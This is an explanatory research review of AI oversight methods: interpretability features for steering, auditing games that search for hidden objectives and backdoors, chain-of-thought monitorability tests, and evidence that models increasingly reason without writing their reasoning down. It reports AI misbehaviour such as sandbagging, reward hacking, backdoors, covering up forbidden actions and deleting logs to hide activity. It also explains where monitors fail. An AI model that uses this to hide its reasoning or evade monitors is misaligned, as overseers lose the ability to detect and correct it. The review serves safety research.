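Many features have little effect on what a model writes, even when their meaning is clear. The researchers therefore selected features that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions when amplified. This raised the average steering score by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5, although the best average was only 0.40 out of 2.

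Their calculation doesn't establish their conclusion that the correlation between interpretability and steering vanishes after this selection. They correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, rather than with the steering score afterwards. If selection had exactly doubled every SAE's steering score, interpretability would have no correlation with the percentage improvement, but the more interpretable SAEs would still steer better in 65% of pairs.

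The weaker conclusion, that interpretability poorly predicts how well a feature works for steering, seems right. The automated score is based on when a feature fires, while steering depends on how the feature's direction changes the output.

Wu and colleagues, who created the steering benchmark used in this study, reported in 2025 that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform those baselines.

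### Searching for a hidden fault

A probe needs labelled examples of a fault, and steering needs a known concept to add or remove, but an overseer may have neither. In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 in which teams with different access to a model searched for its hidden objective. Such games are close to the real task, but unless many teams take part, it is hard to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the team using it.

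AI agents can play the game many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their tool for describing activations in words and had them investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the data that made the model misaligned. This is useful because a developer may not know which data caused a fault, and an outside auditor may not have the data.

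The tool's training rewarded accurate reconstruction but didn't directly reward readable or true descriptions. Even so, in the researchers' tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. This is a rare case in which optimising a measurable quantity also improved something closer to what the researchers wanted. The evidence is limited because the auditors in the benchmark were machines and researchers had chosen the fault.

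Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons, which need no extra training or labelled examples, could do similar work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a tool for reading what their outputs contribute.

| Task | Alternative | How the neurons compared |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
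| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering | Trained methods | About as good |

The detection results agree with those for SAEs. When labelled examples are available, a classifier trained on them is hard to beat. Readable units are more useful when an overseer has only a description of something new to look for.

Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. Some models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. It requires the original model, so it would suit a developer checking the effects of its own training better than someone who has only the fine-tuned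 model.

They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. Testing the models' answers would have missed this, because the models did answer fewer questions correctly. A probe couldn't have explained the fault either. It might have detected that the knowledge was still there, but not what kept the models from using it.

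### Monitorability

For chains of thought, researchers can measure oversight more directly by giving the text to a monitor and counting what it gets right. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this test. The paper calls a model monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from its chain of thought or other internal state. This requires the relevant information to be present and the monitor to understand it.

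Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness. If a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, its written reasoning omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. Guan and colleagues argue that full faithfulness is too strict a requirement for safety and may be impossible to measure, so they care about it only where it affects monitoring.

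OpenAI's tests are of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, much as a hint test does, and ask whether a monitor can recognise the effect on the model.
- **Process tests** ask how the model reached its answer, for example on competition maths.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask about a property of what the model produced, for example on coding tasks that are impossible to complete properly.

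The score is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. In the usual definition, it is

g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases passed)

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it passes no negative cases, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. For the coding model that Anwar and colleagues repaired, the monitor caught 37.4% of hacks with a 4% false alarm rate, so its score is 0.374 × 0.96, or about 0.36.

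Noise can unfairly lower a monitor's score on intervention tests. A monitor can't detect an effect if the intervention had none, so OpenAI excludes problems on which the intervention didn't increase the behaviour in question. But it estimates the increase from just 30 runs with the intervention and 30 without. If an intervention does nothing, about half the problems will show a small increase by chance and stay in the test, and the monitor loses points for failing to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

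Guan and colleagues found that an apparent drop in monitorability was a false alarm. During one training run, a model seemed to become harder to monitor for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, because the prompts had largely stopped making it sandbag. Many of its wrong answers late in training were ordinary mistakes, which the monitor correctly did not label as deliberate.

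The researchers now use 60% of the runs to check that an effect is large compared with the uncertainty in its estimate, and calculate the score on the other 40%. With this correction, too few problems remained after about 600 training steps to report any score. A decline in monitorability between two models therefore needs the same check before anyone attributes it to the models' reasoning.

#### Reasoning and actions

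A monitor's high score doesn't show how much the chain of thought contributed, because the monitor might have caught the same faults from the agent's actions alone. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 runs. A monitor that sees only its actions catches 60 of them, and one that also reads its reasoning catches 85, with no more false alarms. The reasoning accounts for only the 25 additional catches.

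The difference should be largest where the same action can have an innocent or a guilty explanation. An agent may delete a log file to free up disk space or to hide what it did, and the command is the same in both cases. But if the agent copies customer data to an unknown server, the action alone is probably enough evidence of wrongdoing.

The scores that Guan and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 come from monitors that saw only the chain of thought, so they measure how informative the text is but not how many faults an overseer would miss without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish both kinds of figure. It separates the quality of the reasoning (naturalness and faithfulness) from the effectiveness of monitoring (detection and uplift). The paper found that the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave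 out at least one of these four.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Monitoring a chain of thought works best if a model has to write its reasoning down and can't easily choose what the text looks like. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies how both conditions change as developers build better models. It measures how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one.

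| Change during development | Effect that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | More ability to reason without writing |
| Some changes to architecture | More ability to reason without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress with perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at working without written reasoning once fully trained.

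A likely reason for the loss of monitorability is that human writers skip steps. If a text says that 17 boxes of 23 apples make 391 apples, a model can predict "391" confidently only if it does the multiplication before writing the next token. Training it to predict such text better rewards calculation that it doesn't write down. If this is right, the loss is hard to avoid, because better prediction is one of the main ways models become more capable.

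Changes to the architecture can let a model take more consecutive steps between tokens. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 80-layer model in the earlier example went through its layers four times per token, it would have to write at least three tokens to take 1,000 consecutive steps, instead of at least 12.

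This narrows the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues without refuting it. Long computations still have to pass through the text, but the looped model can run longer ones before they do. A task of 200 steps would require written tokens from the ordinary 80-layer model and none from the looped one, so overseers could count on some of the reasoning appearing in the text only with the ordinary model. The argument now depends more on the premise that the most dangerous actions need very long computations, and there is less evidence for that premise.

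A clean chain of thought also becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour when the reasoning reveals less of the misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs and a monitor never raises false alarms. If the reasoning reveals the misbehaviour in 90% of those bad runs, about 0.1% of the runs with clean reasoning are still bad. If it reveals only 60%, the figure rises to about 0.4%, even though the model misbehaves no more often.

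Tests of recent models support the same conclusion. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

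A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, so ability alone doesn't show that monitors are missing more. OpenAI also calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is itself a stand-in for human understanding. Still, together with the lower monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, the measures are fairly good evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring will become less reliable unless developers act to preserve it.

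### Control over written reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published earlier in 2026, reports more reassuring results. It describes more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing it in lower-case letters. The researchers used obedience to these harmless instructions as a measure of how well a model could shape its reasoning if it had something to hide.

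The frontier models tested followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction and kept breaking it, so misunderstanding usually wasn't the cause. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but models that reasoned for longer had less. This is encouraging because the necessity argument is about tasks that need long reasoning. On such tasks, a model would have to disguise its reasoning over thousands of tokens while also solving a hard problem.

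The two OpenAI studies seem to disagree about reinforcement learning. In the earlier one, the control score of a small open model fell by more than a factor of ten during training on maths problems. The later one reports that reinforcement learning can increase control. Both could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Maths training rewards correct answers but not following instructions about how to reason, whereas training on a wider range of tasks might reward following instructions in general. This is only a guess, but if it is right, developers can influence control through what they choose to reward.

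Monitors also catch real misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI already used them to detect reward hacking and other faults in its frontier models and internal agents. Experiments by Anwar and colleagues suggest that training can restore some monitorability after a model has lost it. But the low control scores and OpenAI's description of its monitoring predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are weaker evidence about the models of December 2026.

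Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because people can learn less from models' written reasoning than before. If models think more without writing, overseers have to look at activations instead, and the team now works on monitors that do this. It also investigates misbehaviour, such as attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

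The case for human understanding, and so for stand-ins that track it, is stronger for investigations than for routine detection, because an investigation has to produce an account that people can follow and check. A monitor that reads activations can be a simple probe, and it only has to be accurate.

### A test with people

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A decisive experiment would use human overseers and combine the planted faults of the auditing games, the varied interpretability scores of the steering study, and the strong baselines of the probe study.

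Researchers could train a set of models with different hidden faults, such as a coding assistant that ignores security rules for certain customers. They would then divide auditors into four groups:

1. The first group sees only the model's inputs and outputs.
2. The second also gets a simple tool, such as keyword search or a probe.
3. The third gets an SAE with a low automated interpretability score.
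4. The fourth gets an SAE with a high score that reconstructs the same activations equally well.

Comparing the last two groups would show whether the score matters, and comparing them with the second group would show whether the SAE was worth building. For chains of thought, the last two groups could instead see the same actions, one with reasoning that has a low disclosure rate and the other with reasoning that has a high one.

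Some of the models that auditors examine should have no fault. Otherwise an auditor who always reports something suspicious will look better than a careful one. Auditors should also have to say what the fault is and when it appears, because a developer can do little with a correct hunch that something is wrong.

The experiment would have to be larger than most interpretability studies with human participants. If 50% of auditors find the fault using the low-scoring SAE and 70% find it using the high-scoring one, researchers need about 93 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would require 372 audits, which at two hours each would take 744 hours, or four to five months of full-time work for one person. More audits would be needed if the results varied a lot from one fault to another, as they probably would.

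Two additions would take comparatively little work. Language models could carry out the same audits, to test whether they succeed with the same material as people and could therefore replace people in later studies. The researchers could also train a third SAE directly for a high interpretability score and give it to a fifth group. If those auditors found no more faults than the group with the low-scoring SAE, a high score would no longer indicate a more useful SAE once SAEs were trained to achieve it.
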